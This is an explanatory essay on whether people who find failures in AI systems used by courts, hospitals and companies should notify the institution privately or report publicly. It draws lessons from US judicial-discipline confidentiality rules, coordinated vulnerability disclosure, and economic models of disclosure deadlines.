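# Private notice or public report for AI failures in high-stakes institutions

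## The choice between private notice and public report

Courts, hospitals and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work in which an error can deprive people of their liberty, money or health. Sometimes an outsider notices the error first and has to decide whether to tell the institution privately or report it publicly. People who complain about judges and people who look for security holes in software have faced the same decision for decades. The two groups have developed very different practices, and both have left records.

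Two invented examples show what the decision involves. In the first, a lawyer reads a judge's order against her client, looks up the precedents it cites, and finds that two do not exist. She suspects that someone in the judge's chambers drafted the order with an AI system and that nobody checked it (real judges have signed such orders). In the second, a man asks a company's chatbot what to do about a missed dose of his blood thinner, and it tells him to double the next day's dose. His pharmacist warns him that this could cause dangerous bleeding. He then rephrases the question to the chatbot and gets the same answer.

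The lawyer and the man are both finders, meaning people or organisations that discover a failure and must decide whom to tell. The court and the company are the responsible institutions because each can correct the failure. The affected parties include the lawyer's client and, in the man's case, everyone else who asks the chatbot about a missed dose.

A finder can report a failure to the responsible institution, to a separate body, to the affected parties, or to everyone. To reach the responsible institution, the lawyer can go to the judge, who can withdraw the order, and the man can write to the company. The separate body can be an overseer, such as a judicial conduct commission or a regulator, which has authority over the institution, or a coordinator, which only passes reports between finders and institutions and cannot punish anyone. A report that goes only to the responsible institution,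 an overseer or a coordinator is private notice. A public report is one that anyone can read and that names the institution or the system. A warning to the affected parties alone falls between the two, and it may soon become public if there are many of them.

A finder can report to several audiences in turn. The lawyer might ask the judge to correct the order, file a complaint if the judge refuses, and call a reporter if the complaint brings no result. A finder who starts with private notice can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. Some steps also reach two audiences at once. A motion to correct the order goes to the judge and onto the court's docket, where anyone can normally read it.

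The choice between private notice and public report depends as much on the kind of failure as on the audience. A flaw in an AI system, as the term is used here, is a condition or behaviour that can violate the system's safety or security policy, whether or not it has yet done harm. The advice about blood thinners is a flaw, but a stranger who reads about it can do little except ignore the advice. If the man had instead found a prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to prepare a poison, that would be an exploitable flaw, which other people can use to do harm once they know of it. Software security deals almost entirely with exploitable flaws and judicial discipline hardly ever does, so lessons from either field need adjustment before they are applied to AI.

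### How a complaint about a judge proceeds

The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 governs complaints about federal judges in the United States. Under the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings* (2019), any person or organisation may file a complaint, even if the conduct did not harm them. The complainant writes down what happened, when and where, signs the complaint under penalty of perjury, and files it with the clerk of the regional court of appeals. The clerk promptly sends copies to that circuit's chief judge and to the judge in question. If a submission is unsigned, the chief judge must still consider it as information.

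The chief judge then screens the complaint and can dismiss it, close it, or appoint a special committee. The chief judge can close it if the accused judge has voluntarily corrected the problem, or if an event such as a resignation has made action unnecessary. At this stage the chief judge may make a limited inquiry but may not settle facts that are reasonably in dispute. If a credible complaint comes down to the complainant's word against the accused judge's, a committee has to investigate.

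The committee consists of the chief judge and equal numbers of circuit and district judges, so judges oversee their colleagues. It reports to the circuit's judicial council, which can dismiss the complaint, reprimand the judge privately or publicly, stop assigning the judge new cases for a fixed period, or ask the judge to retire. Only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure.

Very few complaints get that far. U.S. Courts' *Table S-22 Judicial Complaints* (2025) records 1,857 new complaints in the year to September 30, 2025, three referrals to a special committee, and no censure or reprimand of any kind. Of the 1,885 complainants, 1,503 were litigants and 45 were lawyers. Emma Donahue of Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for more open courts, estimates that 95 to 99 percent of complaints are frivolous or fall outside the rules (Donahue (2026), in *How Common Is It for Special Committee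 Members to Not Be Identified?*).

Complaints that fall outside the rules usually attack a ruling. The process deals with a judge's conduct, and even a badly wrong decision does not count as misconduct. Anyone who wants the decision changed must go back to the same court or appeal, as U.S. Courts' *FAQs* (2016) explain. Chief judges dismissed 1,700 complaints in whole or in part that year, and in 1,454 of them one ground was that the allegation concerned the merits of a ruling. State commissions draw the same line. According to the Alabama Judicial Inquiry Commission's *Complaint Questions*, a complaint has no direct effect on the case and does not replace an appeal, which has strict deadlines.

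The lawyer in the example can therefore use a motion or an appeal to get rid of the order, and a complaint to address how the judge came to sign it. A complaint that only points to the invented precedents risks dismissal as an attack on the ruling. She would probably do better with evidence of a habit, such as the judge regularly signing drafts unread. Similarly, under the federal rules, delay in one case is not misconduct unless the judge had an improper motive, but habitual delay across many unrelated cases can be.

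In most federal cases, the public learns nothing official until orders come out after final action, when no one has a right to further review. What the orders reveal depends on how the matter ended.

| How the federal complaint ends | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| The chief judge dismisses it | The order, generally without the judge's name |
| The judge takes voluntary corrective action | The order, generally without the judge's name |
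| Events such as a resignation overtake it | The order; the judicial council decides whether to name the judge |
| The council reprimands or censures the judge privately | An order without the name or the text of the reprimand |
| The council imposes any other sanction | The full order, with the judge's name |

A chief judge or council can confirm earlier that a proceeding exists if public confidence seems to require it.

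Each state has its own system for disciplining judges, and most of these systems date from the 1960s or 1970s, according to *Judicial Misconduct Procedures in All Fifty States and the District of Columbia* (2024), by the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse. A commission screens each complaint and investigates if it seems to have merit. For relatively minor misconduct, most commissions can then issue an advisory letter or a private reprimand. These are forms of private discipline, in which a judge is warned or sanctioned but never publicly named. For serious misconduct, the commission files formal charges and a hearing follows. In nearly every state, the supreme court makes the final decision on a public sanction. As in the federal system, very few complaints get past the initial review. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *10 Year Summary of Commission Activity* (2026) shows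 that 1,683 of the 1,786 cases disposed of in 2025 ended at that stage, and that the commission opened formal proceedings only twice that year.

All states keep a complaint against a judge confidential at first, but they differ on when confidentiality ends. In 26 states it ended when the judicial conduct commission filed formal charges, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial Conduct Reporter* (2019). In six it ended when the judge answered the charges, and in two when the hearing began. Another 13 states waited until the commission recommended public discipline to the supreme court, while Delaware, Hawaii, North Carolina and the District of Columbia waited until the court imposed it. The hearing is now public in 36 states, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial conduct commission data now available using interactive tool* (2025). Arkansas goes furthest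 toward disclosure. After any investigation, its commission's letter to the judge becomes public, even when the letter clears the judge.

The systems that open to the public latest can hide admitted misconduct, as happened in North Carolina. In the fall of 2023, the state's supreme court rejected recommendations to publicly reprimand two judges who had admitted to violating the code of conduct. One had jailed a witness without legal justification. The other had escalated a courtroom argument that ended with a police officer shooting the defendant dead. State law kept the court's decisions confidential, and they came out only because three people with direct knowledge talked to ProPublica.

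Filing a confidential complaint does not usually bar the finder from speaking publicly. The federal rules bind judges, court employees and people who record or transcribe testimony, but not the complainant. Some states try to bind everyone involved, and federal courts have split on whether a state may forbid complainants to reveal, during an investigation, that they have complained. A district court in Florida ruled in 1990 that it may not, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in 1994 that it may. But the Second Circuit also held that a state may never stop complainants from describing what they themselves saw. The lawyer could therefore file her complaint and still publish the two invented citations, which are already in a public order.

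### How a vulnerability report proceeds

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes the usual way to report one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It advises vendors, the companies that make the software, so it describes how reporting should work.

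The finder confirms the weakness with as little intrusion as possible and looks up the vendor's disclosure policy, which should be on its website. The finder then sends the vendor a summary, ideally with a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the attack works). The vendor acknowledges the report within two or three business days, then judges how dangerous the weakness is and writes a fix, which it should let the finder test. When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory readable without a login. A good advisory lists the affected versions, how severe the problem is, whether attackers are already using it, and what customers should do.

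The advisory carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability and the record that describes it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, is CVE-2014-0160. The number gives the vendor, its customers and the makers of security tools a common name for the vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and a vendor can become one for its own products.

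A coordinator gets involved when the vendor does not answer, or when one weakness affects many companies' products. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product, its version, a technical description and the conditions an attacker would need. Finders may use a pseudonym, and the center shares their contact details with vendors unless the finder objects. CISA also coordinates reports, including those about medical devices and industrial control systems. A coordinator cannot discipline a vendor, and much of its leverage comes from its ability to publish.

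The disclosure deadline is the part of this practice that judicial discipline lacks. It is the date on which the finder will publish whether or not anyone has corrected the failure. Under the CISA guide, a vendor's policy may set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, and both sides should adjust the timing if a fix needs longer. A person who complains about a federal judge has 42 days to seek review of a dismissal, but the chief judge has no fixed deadline. Pending complaints against federal judges rose from 682 to 814 in the year to September 2025.

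The software industry took a long time to arrive at this arrangement. The CERT Coordination Center was founded in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. In its first years the center generally kept reports quiet until vendors had a fix, and finders complained that this let some vendors do nothing. From 1993 many finders turned to Bugtraq, a public mailing list for full disclosure, the immediate publication of a flaw with its technical details. Vendors objected that this helped attackers before customers could protect themselves. A compromise emerged from about 2000, when the CERT Coordination Center announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not a fix was available. Microsoft promoted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in 2010, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for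 security flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made a 90-day deadline familiar from 2014.

Coordinated disclosure means private notice first and publication once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. It has become the official norm. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers who operate there to maintain a disclosure policy, and the CISA guide warns vendors against non-disclosure agreements that would permanently silence a finder. Complaints about judges and vulnerability reports both begin with private notice, but most complaints end without the judge being publicly named, while a vulnerability report is supposed to end with the product's name on a public page.

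### Five outcomes for comparing the two choices

A customary practice does not necessarily protect anyone. Private notice and public report can be compared on five outcomes, the first of which is the time from the finder's first report to correction. This time depends on what counts as correction. In the lawyer's case, it could be when a court withdraws the order or when the judge changes the habit that produced it. In software, it could be when the vendor releases a fix or when customers install it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often change it for all users at once, which removes the delay between release and installation.

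The harm an AI failure causes before it is corrected depends on how long the failure lasts and how much damage it does each day. A public report may lead to a faster correction, but if the flaw is exploitable, it may also increase the daily damage, so the total harm can be greater even when the failure is corrected sooner.

Repetition covers the same judge doing the same thing again, another judge doing it, or a vendor shipping the same kind of weakness in its next product. In its commentary on the federal rules, the Judicial Conference of the United States names preventing recurrence as one of two overarching goals for action on misconduct, along with preventing harm to the people affected. CISA and its partners tell vendors to search their products for other examples of any weakness a finder reports.

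A correction can also be made without telling the people affected. If the company quietly repairs the chatbot tonight, the woman who got the advice this afternoon still plans to take her double dose in the morning. A litigant who never hears that a judge relied on invented precedents has no reason to reopen the case. Under the federal commentary, a judge's corrective action may sometimes be inadequate unless the injured person learns what it was. In Alaska, by contrast, the commission tells a complainant that it has taken appropriate corrective action but by law cannot say what the action was. The software equivalent is the silent fix, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it. Customers are less likely to install an update if they do not know that it fixes a vulnerability.

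The last outcome is harm to the wrongly accused. The lawyer may have searched the wrong database, and the man may have misread the chatbot's answer. A public report would then damage a judge or a company that had done nothing wrong, and a later retraction might not undo it. The share of complaints that overseers dismiss is a poor measure of this risk. *A Study of State Judicial Discipline Sanctions* (Gray, 2002) put that share at more than 80 percent in the states, but many of those complaints fail because they belong in an appeal, and a dismissal on that ground does not settle whether the ruling was wrong. The lawyer's complaint could be dismissed for the same reason while both invented citations remain in the order.

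## Arguments and models for secrecy and for publication

Lawyers who favour confidential complaints worry about retaliation against complainants and damage to innocent judges, while security researchers who favour private notice worry that a public report will show criminals how to attack. A good argument for secrecy in one field may therefore not apply in the other.

### The case for confidential complaints about judges

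The lawyers' case for secrecy appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), where Virginia relied on it. In October 1975 the Virginian Pilot, a newspaper, accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a judge, and named the judge. Virginia treated the disclosure of such proceedings as a crime, and a trial court fined the newspaper's owner, Landmark Communications, $500. Virginia's highest court upheld the conviction. All seven U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse it.

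By then 47 states had procedures for disciplining judges. The Court gave three general reasons for keeping complaints confidential. Confidentiality protects people from retaliation, which encourages them to complain and testify. It spares judges the damage of unfounded charges, at least until a commission has sorted the serious complaints from the frivolous ones. It also maintains confidence in the courts, which early news of groundless complaints could weaken. The Court added that a judge who faces removal is more likely to resign if that avoids publicity, and that a commission can raise a minor complaint with a judge without making it public.

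The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that these interests were legitimate, and Landmark did not dispute that Virginia could run its commission in private. The dispute was over whether Virginia could punish an outsider for publishing true information. The Court placed such reporting near the core of what the First Amendment protects and found Virginia's reasons for punishing it too weak. The state had offered little more than conjecture that its commission needed criminal penalties to function, and more than 40 states with similar commissions ran them without penalties for outsiders. The Court also held that the punishment could not be justified by harm to the reputation of a judge or of the courts as an institution.

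Virginia's highest court had also ruled that publication posed a clear and present danger to the administration of justice. It acknowledged that it had no facts to show this and relied on the legislature's judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must examine the danger for themselves, and that only an extremely serious and imminent danger would be enough. It found that the risk from the article fell far short of that standard, and that the commission could remove much of the risk through careful internal procedures.

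*Landmark* protects reporters more clearly than it protects their sources, because the decision did not settle whether a state may punish participants, such as commission staff and witnesses, who break confidentiality. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, thought a state could punish people who break confidentiality but not a newspaper that publishes what they disclose.

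Lawful publication can still do more harm than good, so a finder should weigh the reasons for confidentiality separately from the legal question before the Court.

A lawyer who complains about a judge she will appear before next month risks retaliation. Keeping her complaint from the public helps her only if the commission also keeps her name from the judge. Virginia told the U.S. Supreme Court that the judge never learned who had complained and that the commission brought any further complaint in its own name. A federal judge, however, gets a copy of the complaint. Secrecy may then leave the complainant more exposed than publicity would, because nobody is watching for retaliation. Since the protection exists for the complainant's benefit, she can waive it for herself, but not for a court employee who told her in confidence how the judge's chambers work.

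The concern about unfounded charges is strongest early in a case. Commissions dismiss the great majority of complaints, and even an accurate report of an investigation can hurt an innocent judge, because many readers will take the investigation as a sign of guilt. The concern no longer applies once a commission has found misconduct, so it does not support keeping discipline private. It is also weaker when the public can check the evidence. Any reader with access to a legal database can check two citations in a public order, but the public cannot tell who is right when a complaint rests on one person's account of a conversation in chambers.

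Public confidence is a weaker reason for secrecy, because it applies only if the complaints are groundless. When a complaint is true, secrecy preserves trust the judge has not earned. The Court quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Hugo Black, who expected enforced silence to produce more resentment and suspicion than respect. But Black was also guessing, and neither side in *Landmark* had measured how publicity affects trust in courts.

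Some experience supported the argument from quiet resignations. An official of California's commission told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that at least two or three judges a year retired or resigned rather than face charges. A quick departure protects future litigants but doesn't help past ones who never hear of the misconduct. It also depends on the prospect of publicity, because a judge resigns quietly to avoid a public proceeding. Once the charges are public, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed, the judge has little to lose by fighting them. In this respect, the threat of publication may achieve more than publication itself, and economists have reached a similar conclusion about software companies.

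### Publication as a threat to software vendors

Publishing a software flaw can both help and endanger the software's users. Users who know about the flaw can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine, and their knowing gives the vendor a reason to fix it quickly. But attackers read the same report, and until a fix exists many users have no good defence. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, pointed out that both sides of the debate over full disclosure assumed that an attacker would probably find the flaw eventually, even if the original finder said nothing.

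Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a mathematical model of how long to keep a software flaw secret. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, receives a report of a flaw and tries to minimise the total cost to society. It sets a disclosure deadline and keeps the flaw secret until then. The vendor, knowing the deadline, decides how fast to work on a fix. Meanwhile an attacker may find the flaw independently, and the chance of this grows with time.

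The deadline matters because the vendor pays to speed up a fix, while its customers bear most of the losses from delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing a fix one day sooner costs a vendor $10,000 and saves its customers $50,000 in losses from attacks. If lost sales and complaints cost the vendor a tenth of what its customers lose, finishing a day sooner saves it only $5,000, so it does not hurry. If publication at the deadline would triple the customers' losses to $150,000 a day, each day of delay after the deadline would cost the vendor $15,000, and spending $10,000 to avoid that day would be worthwhile. A vendor that bore none of its customers' losses would have no reason to meet the deadline.

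In the model, the coordinator does better by setting a deadline than by choosing instant publication or permanent secrecy. Instant publication exposes customers to attack before even a diligent vendor could have written a fix. Permanent secrecy lets the vendor work at its own pace, which gives attackers more time to find the flaw. The deadline should therefore be earlier than the vendor would like, even though some vendors will miss it. According to Ozment, who summarised an earlier version of the model, the result also held when some users failed to install the fix. But Ozment objected that Arora and colleagues had not properly weighed the harm of early disclosure against the risk that an attacker would find the flaw. A disclosure policy also affects the quality of the fix.

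The model supports a deadline, but not the same one for every flaw. In a related model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, which Ozment also described, the best deadline depends on how hard the fix is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. When one flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them release a fix.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that, in its model, releasing an update can be the best policy only when attackers can search cheaply for flaws that nobody else knows about. The update reveals the flaw it repairs, so if searching is expensive, attackers mostly learn of a flaw they would not have found.

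### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, went further and doubted that a finder should tell even the vendor. In the 2004 workshop version, he assumed that a vendor who learns of a flaw announces it and releases a fix on the same day. Attackers then learn of the flaw and attack users who have not installed the fix, causing harm P (for public). If the finder keeps quiet, an attacker may still find the flaw and exploit it in secret, causing harm S, until somebody notices. The vendor then announces the flaw, and harm P follows as well.

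| | Nobody finds the flaw again | An attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The finder tells the vendor | P | P |
| The finder keeps quiet | 0 | S + P |

Suppose r is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, S is the harm from secret attacks, and P is the harm from public ones. Telling the vendor then lowers the expected harm only when r × (S + P) is greater than P. If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, the finder should tell the vendor only if r exceeds 80 percent.

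Rescorla thought that r was probably small. If finders were using up a limited supply of flaws, each program should yield fewer of them as it aged, and any given flaw would probably be found again. He looked for such a decline in a public database of flaws from 1997 to 2002 and found only weak signs of one. On the most favourable reading, it took about two and a half years to find half of a program's flaws. He also argued that later losses count for less, even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually. With a discount rate of 3 to 12 percent a year, telling the vendor now would be worthwhile only if a flaw cost at least 12 to 52 percent more when an attacker found it first.

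Rescorla made an exception for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, since reporting those has an immediate benefit. He also acknowledged that the calculation would change if a vendor could repair a flaw without revealing it. He set aside the possibility that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, because he knew of no good data on it. The cost P in his calculation starts only when the fix is ready, so he never compared a quick fix with a slow one. Arora and colleagues built their model around that comparison, which is one reason the two analyses reach such different conclusions.

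Critics disputed the estimate of r. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience people tended to find the same bugs, and Rescorla conceded that the question needed more study. Ozment then looked for such duplicate finds in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credited outside finders with 182 flaws, and for 14 of them (7.69 percent), Ozment confirmed that at least two people had found the flaw independently while Microsoft was preparing the fix. He reasoned that people find the same flaws because they use the same search tools, concentrate on the same small parts of a program, and look everywhere for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. He expected his count to be too low, since Microsoft may not have credited every later report.

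Later estimates of the rediscovery rate varied with the flaws studied. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and put the rate at 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system. RAND, a research organisation, reported a lower rate of about 5.7 percent a year for flaws that their owners had kept secret, according to a press release that Flashpoint quoted. Those flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, so at that rate the chance of rediscovery over those years would be about 33 percent.

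These rates show that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but they alone do not refute Rescorla. Rearranging his condition shows how much damage secret attacks must do, compared with public ones, before telling the vendor is worthwhile.

| Estimate | Rediscovery rate | Secret attacks must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, Microsoft flaws awaiting a fix | 7.69% | 12 times as much as public ones |
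| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 6.9 times as much |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times as much |
| RAND's annual rate, over 6.9 years | about 33% | twice as much |

The ratios in the upper rows are probably too high, because Rescorla's r covers the whole life of the software, while Ozment counted only the months before a fix. All the estimates also leave out attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do little damage because attackers soon hit a machine whose owner is paying attention, and he cited a claim that flaws leak out after about a month. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor lasted much longer, 312 days on average, before disclosure.

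Rediscovery bears more directly on the choice between private notice and public report. If someone else finds about one flaw in 13 while the vendor is still working on it, each extra month of secrecy carries a risk, and the vendor should have a deadline. Ozment drew this conclusion from his own figures.

AI tools have probably made those figures too low. In April and May 2026, open-source developers debated in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) whether secrecy still served any purpose for flaws found with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Keeping a flaw secret takes developers time and effort. That effort may be wasted if someone else can put the same question to the same model, and if that person is a criminal, attacks can begin while the developers are still keeping the secret. Greg KH (2026), who works on the Linux operating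 system's kernel, or core, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files across a network, were reported by more than one person.

An attacker does not need the most advanced model to do this. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on files containing flaws that other AI systems had discovered. Over repeated runs the models found most of the flaws again, although no single run did. But the models were given the right files, which an attacker would first have to find. Also in 2026, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw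 published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready.

Tools that make vulnerabilities easier to find strengthen the case for short deadlines, but they also make publication more dangerous. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a fix or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. So far, the public record shows less change than either point would suggest. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix and the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

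### A worked example with invented numbers

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. The effect of publication on the speed of a fix is also invented here, though researchers have measured it for real software. Suppose a flaw in an AI system causes 10 harms a day. If the finder notifies the company privately and sets no deadline, the company takes 60 days to fix the flaw, which causes 600 harms in that time.

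If the finder publishes at once, the company hurries and fixes the problem in 24 days. Users who read the report avoid 30 percent of the existing harm, which reduces it to 7 harms a day. But attackers read the report too and add 20 successful attacks a day. The total is 27 harms a day, or 648 over the 24 days. This is slightly more than under private notice, even though publication cuts the repair time by more than half.

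If nobody can exploit the flaw, the 20 attacks disappear. Publication then costs 7 harms a day for 24 days, or 168.

The finder can also give private notice with a disclosure deadline. Suppose the company believes the finder will publish and therefore has a fix ready in 30 days. The flaw then causes 300 harms, half as many as under private notice without a deadline.

| What the finder does | Days to a fix | Harms a day | Total harms |
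|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice, no deadline | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Private notice, credible deadline | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Immediate publication, exploitable flaw | 24 | 27 | 648 |
| Immediate publication, flaw nobody can exploit | 24 | 7 | 168 |

Whether publication does less harm than private notice depends on how many attacks publication adds. If it adds *a* attacks a day, it does (7 + *a*) × 24 harms. Private notice without a deadline does 600 harms, so the two break even at 18 added attacks a day, and publication does less harm below that. With a credible deadline, private notice does only 300 harms, and publication does less than that only if it adds fewer than 5.5 attacks a day.

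The gap between 600 and 648 is small, and a finder would rarely know *a* well enough to trust so close a result. The calculation also assumes that warned users avoid some of the existing harm but none of the new attacks. If they avoided 30 percent of both, publication would lead to 504 harms, fewer than private notice without a deadline.

Rediscovery can also reverse the result. Suppose that, under private notice, attackers might find the flaw on their own on day 30 and add 20 attacks a day until the fix, for 600 additional harms. An 8 percent chance of this adds 48 harms on average, which exactly cancels private notice's advantage over publication. The closeness to Ozment's 7.69 percent is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a modest rate of rediscovery can matter when the options are close. The deadline option is less sensitive to rediscovery. Even if attackers were certain to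 find the flaw halfway through the 30 days, the total would be 600 harms, still below the 648 from immediate publication.

The deadline works only if the company believes the finder will publish. If the company ignores the private notice, the finder publishes on day 30, and the company then needs another 24 days, there are 300 harms before publication and 648 after it. The total of 948 is the worst outcome in the table. With these numbers, a deadline still leads to fewer harms on average than open-ended private notice if the company meets it more than about 54 percent of the time.

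### Which AI failures the security argument covers

The case for secrecy in software depends almost entirely on the 20 added attacks, so it applies to exploitable flaws, such as the poison prompt, but not to the advice about blood thinners or, in general, to invented citations in a judge's order. For flaws that nobody can exploit, publication results in 168 harms in the example, fewer than even the credible deadline does.

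Rescorla's argument for silence fails when applied to the same flaws. In his table, a flaw that nobody finds again does no harm. That is true of a hidden weakness that is harmless until an attacker uses it, but the advice about blood thinners endangers patients whether or not anyone has recognised it as a flaw. His argument is also weaker for exploitable flaws in a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because attackers often have no chance to study the fix and then attack users who haven't installed it. Private notice to such a company can therefore be worthwhile even if Rescorla was right about ordinary software.

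Some cases fall in between. If a newspaper reports that a judge signs AI drafts without checking them, a dishonest lawyer might put invented precedents in briefs, hoping the judge's system will repeat them. The finder has to consider what a reader could do with the information, which may depend on how much detail the report contains. Suppose a report that names the chatbot and the danger but withholds the prompt adds 5 attacks a day instead of 20. In the example, immediate publication would then result in 288 harms, about the same as with a credible deadline.

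A lawyer who wants to keep the invented citations quiet must therefore rely on the reasons in *Landmark*, such as the danger of retaliation or of accusing the wrong person. The calculations above leave out these reasons and apply only to real flaws, whereas a false report does harm without preventing any. For a flaw that nobody can exploit, publication prevents 432 more harms than private notice without a deadline. If one public report in ten is false, publication is still better unless each false report does as much damage as 3,888 of the harms it is meant to prevent. If half are false, that threshold falls to 432. A finder who can check the evidence before publishing, as the lawyer can by searching a second database, can reduce the risk of a false report with little effort.

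The example also counts a fatal overdose and a wasted afternoon as one harm each, and it treats every fix as complete, though hurried repairs may fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The sums include only harm between the finder noticing the flaw and the first fix, so they leave out earlier harm and later repeat misconduct by the same judge.

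Discouraging people from reporting failures could matter more than any of these. Suppose a flaw that nobody can exploit runs for a year if no one reports it, doing 3,650 harms. If making every report public deterred more than about one finder in eight, the extra harm from unreported flaws would cancel the advantage of publication over private notice. The number deterred would depend partly on whether publicity identified them. A public report can name the court or company without naming the finder.

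## What the records of judicial discipline show

If private discipline protects litigants, most judges who receive it should stop the misconduct. A researcher could check this by following these judges for several years, but the commissions keep their names secret, so outsiders have to rely on published totals, a few audits and one large press investigation.

### California's two studies

The most detailed totals come from California, where the Commission on Judicial Performance released two studies of its own cases, in 2002 and 2012. According to the commission's *Publications*, the studies had no precedent in the country.

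The Commission on Judicial Performance's *Summary of Discipline Statistics 1990–1999* covers all 499 cases of discipline against California judges in the 1990s. A judge disciplined twice in the decade appears twice. Sanctions range from advisory letters to removal from office. For each case, the staff recorded seven facts, including the type of misconduct, who complained, and whether the judge had been disciplined before. The commission published the figures without interpreting them and ran no statistical tests.

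In 191 of the 499 cases, or 38.3 percent, the judge already had discipline on record. The judge had one earlier case in 114 of these, two in 43, and three or more in 34. The share of cases with prior discipline varied by year, from 26 percent in 1993 to 56 percent in 1999.

The second study covers 790 cases against trial judges from 1990 to 2009. In the second decade of that period, about 55 percent of all discipline went to judges who had been disciplined before, according to the ABA Journal's *California Stats Show Elected Judges Disciplined More Often than Appointed Judges*.

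The first study does not separate private from public discipline, but other records do. The Commission on Judicial Performance's *1992 Annual Report* lists 40 advisory letters, 11 private admonishments and 3 public reprovals, so 51 of that year's 54 cases were private. CalCoastNews' *Small town judges more likely to be disciplined* (2012) reports that most of the 878 disciplinary actions from 1990 through 2011 were also private. The Commission on Judicial Performance (2023) gave figures for 1995 through 2022 that add up to 868 private sanctions and 173 public ones, so 83 percent were private.

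The first study also shows who brought matters to the commission's attention.

| Source of the complaint, 1990–1999 | Share of all complaints | Share of cases ending in discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants, their families and friends | 78.9% | 34.7% |
| Lawyers | 7.6% | 29.9% |
| Judges and court staff | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Anonymous letters, news reports and similar sources | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| Other people who gave their names | 9.8% | 14.0% |

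A lawyer's complaint was about nine times as likely as a litigant's to end in discipline. Litigants probably complain more often about rulings, which the commission cannot change, so the gap does not prove that the commission takes lawyers more seriously. Judges and court staff rarely complained, perhaps because staff fear reprisals, but their complaints often led to discipline, as did anonymous letters and news reports. A public report can therefore start a disciplinary case, though it may still end in a private sanction.

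### Why the repeat rate does not show that private discipline failed

Laurie Levenson, a law professor at Loyola, said of the second study that repeat offenders suggest a problem with the oversight itself. She may be right about California, but the repeat rate is poor evidence of a problem there.

Both studies start from a new case and look back at the judge's record. A judge who receives an advisory letter and reforms has no later case, so neither study counts the successes of private discipline. Even if 95 of every 100 judges reformed after a warning, the other five could make up a large share of later cases.

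Some repetition would also occur by chance. In an average year of the 1990s, the commission disciplined 31.4 of every 1,000 judges. If it had chosen judges at random at that rate, a judge with ten years on the bench would have had about a 27 percent chance of an earlier case. The observed figure of 38 percent is about 11 percentage points higher.

The rate can rise even if repeat misconduct does not. The first study included 496 cases against trial judges, so about 294 of the 790 are from the second decade. These counts and the 55 percent figure allow a rough comparison.

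| | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 499 | about 294 |
| Judge had earlier discipline | 191 | about 162 |
| Judge had no earlier discipline | 308 | about 132 |
| Repeat rate | 38% | about 55% |

Repeat cases fell by about 15 percent, but the repeat rate rose because first-time cases fell by more than half. Green (2012) reported in *Private warnings to state judges down by half* that private warnings had halved. One possible reason is the California Supreme Court's 1999 ruling that an advisory letter counts as discipline, which the commission had denied. The commission may then have sent fewer letters for minor first offences. But Gray (2012), in *Report analyzes discipline of California trial judges, 1990-2009*, quoted the study's warning that its data could not show what caused the decline.

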